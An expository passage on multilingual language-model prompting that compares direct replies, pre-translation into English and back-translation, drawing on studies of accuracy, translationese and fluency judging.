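In the Japanese question recorded by Diskind and colleagues, the district shares its name with the company that built it, Preconsa, so the question contained its own answer. Japanese usually spells foreign names by sound in its own script, so a translator must guess the original spelling. The model wrote "Prikon", dropping the last syllable, then said in English that it had no information about the district and that the name might be misspelled. The Japanese reply also used the shortened name, so the user was told that nothing could be found about a district they had not mentioned.

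When the model could choose its own language, it picked Spanish, spelled the name correctly and identified the company. Both the spelling and the language used to recall the fact had changed, so an English question about the "Preconsa district" might have worked just as well. In the examples about Stiglitz and Gloriao, the names reached English intact and the model still answered wrongly, so translation was not obviously at fault.

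The researchers picked these examples because the English route failed and the other succeeded, so the examples do not show how common such errors are. On the same test, going through English still raised accuracy on Japanese questions overall.

A garbled name can reduce agreement between languages as well as accuracy, because it may be garbled in only one of them. A translator can copy "Preconsa" from a Spanish question, where it is in Latin letters, but may garble it when translating the same question from Japanese. The model then receives two different English questions and may give different answers.

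Suppose translation garbles the name in 10% of Japanese questions and in no Spanish ones, and produces identical English for the rest. The model answers 70% of questions correctly when the name is intact and none when it is garbled. If the garbled questions are as hard as the others on average, accuracy is 70% in Spanish and 63% in Japanese. The Spanish and Japanese answers match on the 90% of questions with identical English. They may also match on another 3%, where the name is garbled in Japanese but the model answers wrongly in both languages. If Korean translations garbled the same names in the same way, Korean and Japanese answers would always match, but accuracy would still be 63%.

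### Three ways to deliver the reply

The simplest option is to leave the reply in English, which avoids a second translation. But an English reply is useless to someone who cannot read English, and the German user could hardly send an English note to Frau Vogel.

Another option is to give the model the English prompt and ask it to reply in the user's language. The model can then use all the information in the prompt. If the English version says that Frau Vogel suggested informal terms, the model can infer that the message needs *du*. But it also has to write well in German, and smaller models can fail at this even when they get the answer right.

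In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.2-3B factual questions directly in several languages and converted its intermediate states into words to see which answers appeared before the final one. In 21.7% of the cases the model got wrong, the correct answer had appeared in English, but the model didn't produce the right word in the user's language. When told only to translate the expected answers from English, it got 56.1% right. An explicit translation step would therefore correct some answers, but a model this small would still mistranslate many.

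Translating the answer back into the user's language suits models that write much better in English. However, a translator that receives only the finished message, "Can you come on Friday?", cannot determine whether to address Frau Vogel with the informal German *du* or the formal *Sie*.

#### Summaries and open-ended answers

For news summaries, it seems to matter little whether the model writes in the user's language or writes in English and the output is then translated. *Beyond English* reports the correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and the output language across all combinations of translated and untranslated parts. In ten languages, the correlations ranged from −0.14 in Nepali to +0.10 in Portuguese, with positive values favoring the original language. The correlations favored English in all four low-resource languages, but only the result for Uzbek was statistically significant.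 The paper's advice to have models write in English for such languages therefore rests on a small effect.

The choice of translator seems to matter more for short answers than for summaries. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama-2-70B-Chat's summaries in high-resource languages scored 33.1 with Google Translate and 32.4 with NLLB. On short factual questions, it scored 38.7 with Google Translate and 17.8 with NLLB. A short answer is often a bare name, which a translator must translate without context. Mistakes in translating the questions may have contributed too.

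Liu and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks the model to restate and work through the task in English, which is close to self-translation in one call. It did badly on summaries. ChatGPT's score in high-resource languages fell from 32.5 with a plain prompt in the original language to 22.8, and Llama's score in low-resource languages fell from 26.8 to 11.5. These scores count words shared with a reference summary, so even an accurate summary would score poorly if it were in the wrong language or mixed with the model's working.

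In the ShareGPT comparison of open-ended requests, return translation scored higher for Llama but not always for ChatGPT. GPT-4o gave each reply a single overall score, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from fluency.

### How natural the replies sound

In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of translation in text from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The models continued European Parliament speeches in German and Spanish, either by writing directly in the language or by writing in English, which Google Translate then translated. A classifier trained on original speeches and human translations labeled each text as translated or not. The table shows the share labeled as translated, with machine translations of human-written speeches for comparison.

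| Text | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by Gemini | 60.2% | 56.6% |
| Written directly by Llama | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Human speech translated by Gemini | 100% | 99.6% |
| Human speech translated by Llama | 100% | 95.3% |

Text that models write directly in a language clearly has fewer traces of translation than translated text, but it still has some. The models may do much of their processing in English, or they may have learned from translated web pages. In German, Google's translations of the models' English texts also looked more like translations than the texts the models wrote directly in German. Llama's Spanish was an exception, perhaps because the translated version contained unusually few articles, and frequent use of *el* is one of the classifier's signs of translation.

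The exact percentages depend on the classifier's training data. When it was trained on speeches confirmed to come from native speakers, the share for the models' translations fell to between 61% and 90%.

Readers may not notice most of these traces. Valentini and colleagues had a native speaker of each language judge 60 sentences. The German reader thought that 37.5% of the sentences Llama had written directly were translations, but none of Gemini's. The Spanish reader thought that 28.6% of each model's directly written sentences were translations. Readers mostly objected to odd words or word combinations, while the classifier also picks up patterns such as how often a German text uses *auch* ("also"). The readers were members of the research team, and the percentages suggest that they saw only seven or eight sentences of each kind.

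#### Ratings by native speakers

Larger studies with native speakers show roughly how well models write, but none compares the three kinds of reply. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of replies in 47 language varieties from systems including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The models were prompted directly, in the same language as their replies. On a scale from 1 to 5, fluency averaged 4.01 and tone 3.48, which suggests that models in 2025 wrote fairly fluent text in many languages without translation, though their tone was weaker.

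Language models translate less well than people do in at least one low-resource language. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) reports ratings of 100 medical texts translated into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Fluency averaged 3.86 for the model's translations and 4.33 for human ones, while medical accuracy averaged 4.18 and 4.53. If a model translated its English answers into Tetun about as well, patients would get mostly accurate advice in noticeably less natural language. The study did not test how a model would do if it wrote directly in Tetun.

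Translations can be stilted even between widely spoken languages. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) found that unnatural wording was common when several models translated between English and Chinese or German. It traced the problem partly to stilted training examples, and reported more natural translations after researchers improved or removed them.

### Measures that miss unnatural wording

Most of the scores used to compare direct prompting with pre-translation do not penalize a reply that is correct but awkward. A multiple-choice test, for example, scores only the chosen answer, not the model's prose. In *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which studied small models trained on machine-translated text, a fluency test revealed differences between the translation systems that multiple-choice scores had largely hidden.

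Tests of factual answers don't measure fluency either. Diskind and colleagues used an automatic judge that did not score phrasing, so a stilted Japanese sentence counted the same as a natural one.

Word overlap, the usual measure for summaries, is sensitive to wording but does not reliably measure fluency. A natural sentence can score lower than a clumsy one if it shares fewer words with the reference. *Beyond English* warns that the problem is worse in languages such as Persian, where word order is flexible and one word can take many forms.

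Language models are not fully reliable judges of fluency. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared automatic judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The automatic and human ratings were moderately correlated for grammar (0.46), but for correct use of the language the correlation was only 0.16 and not statistically significant. The automatic judges rated an old GPT-2 model slightly higher than YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B on correct use, by 2.66 to 2.56, while native speakers rated YandexGPT much higher, by 3.82 to 2.33.

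Whitehouse and colleagues found weaknesses in model judges across many more languages. When shown two replies, the best judge without special training agreed with people on which was better, or that they were tied, only 59% of the time. Training on human ratings brought one judge close to human annotators. But when the researchers used a trained judge to improve another model, automatic ratings showed 0.6 points more improvement than human ratings did.

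The most reliable way to assess fluency and accuracy is to have native speakers rate them separately. In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026), a study of Romansh, people rated fluency without seeing the source text and accuracy with it. A reader who has just seen the original may not notice that a sentence is awkward, because they already know what it is meant to say.

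### Self-translation and external translation fail differently

When a model translates its own prompts, the same gap in its knowledge can affect both steps. For example, it may mistranslate the Swahili word *miale* (flashes) as "currents" and then correctly solve the wrong problem. The English prompt will look normal, so the model will have no sign of the mistake when it answers in the second call.

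A separate translation system may correctly translate a word that the language model gets wrong. When Liu and colleagues compared translations of mathematics problems with the original English, Google's were the closest in every language except Japanese. But a separate system is not always better, since ChatGPT and Llama beat NLLB, a dedicated translation model, in high-resource languages, though not in some low-resource ones.

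Misreading is probably less of a problem for strong models in the languages they know well. Skorobogat and colleagues examined every error that Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking made on a test of regional knowledge in 11 languages. In Bengali and Chinese, more than 96% of the errors came from not knowing the facts rather than from misunderstanding the question. A separate translator would have had little misunderstanding to fix in those languages and could have introduced mistakes of its own.

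A separate translator can also lose details that the answering model needs. It might translate *wegen des Regens* and *wegen dem Regen* identically because the difference would not matter in most texts, and the answering model then cannot recover the German. A model that translates and answers in one call can leave those words in German when the question is about them. It can also use the earlier conversation to choose *du* when it translates its reply.

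A model may not use the original even when it is available. The Preconsa error happened in this kind of one-call translation. The model identified a possible misspelling but did not check it against the Japanese name, which was still in its context.

Developers can give a separate translator the whole conversation or, as Kang and colleagues did, show the answering model the original prompt alongside the English. With the second option, answers agree less across languages than they would if the model saw only a shared English prompt.
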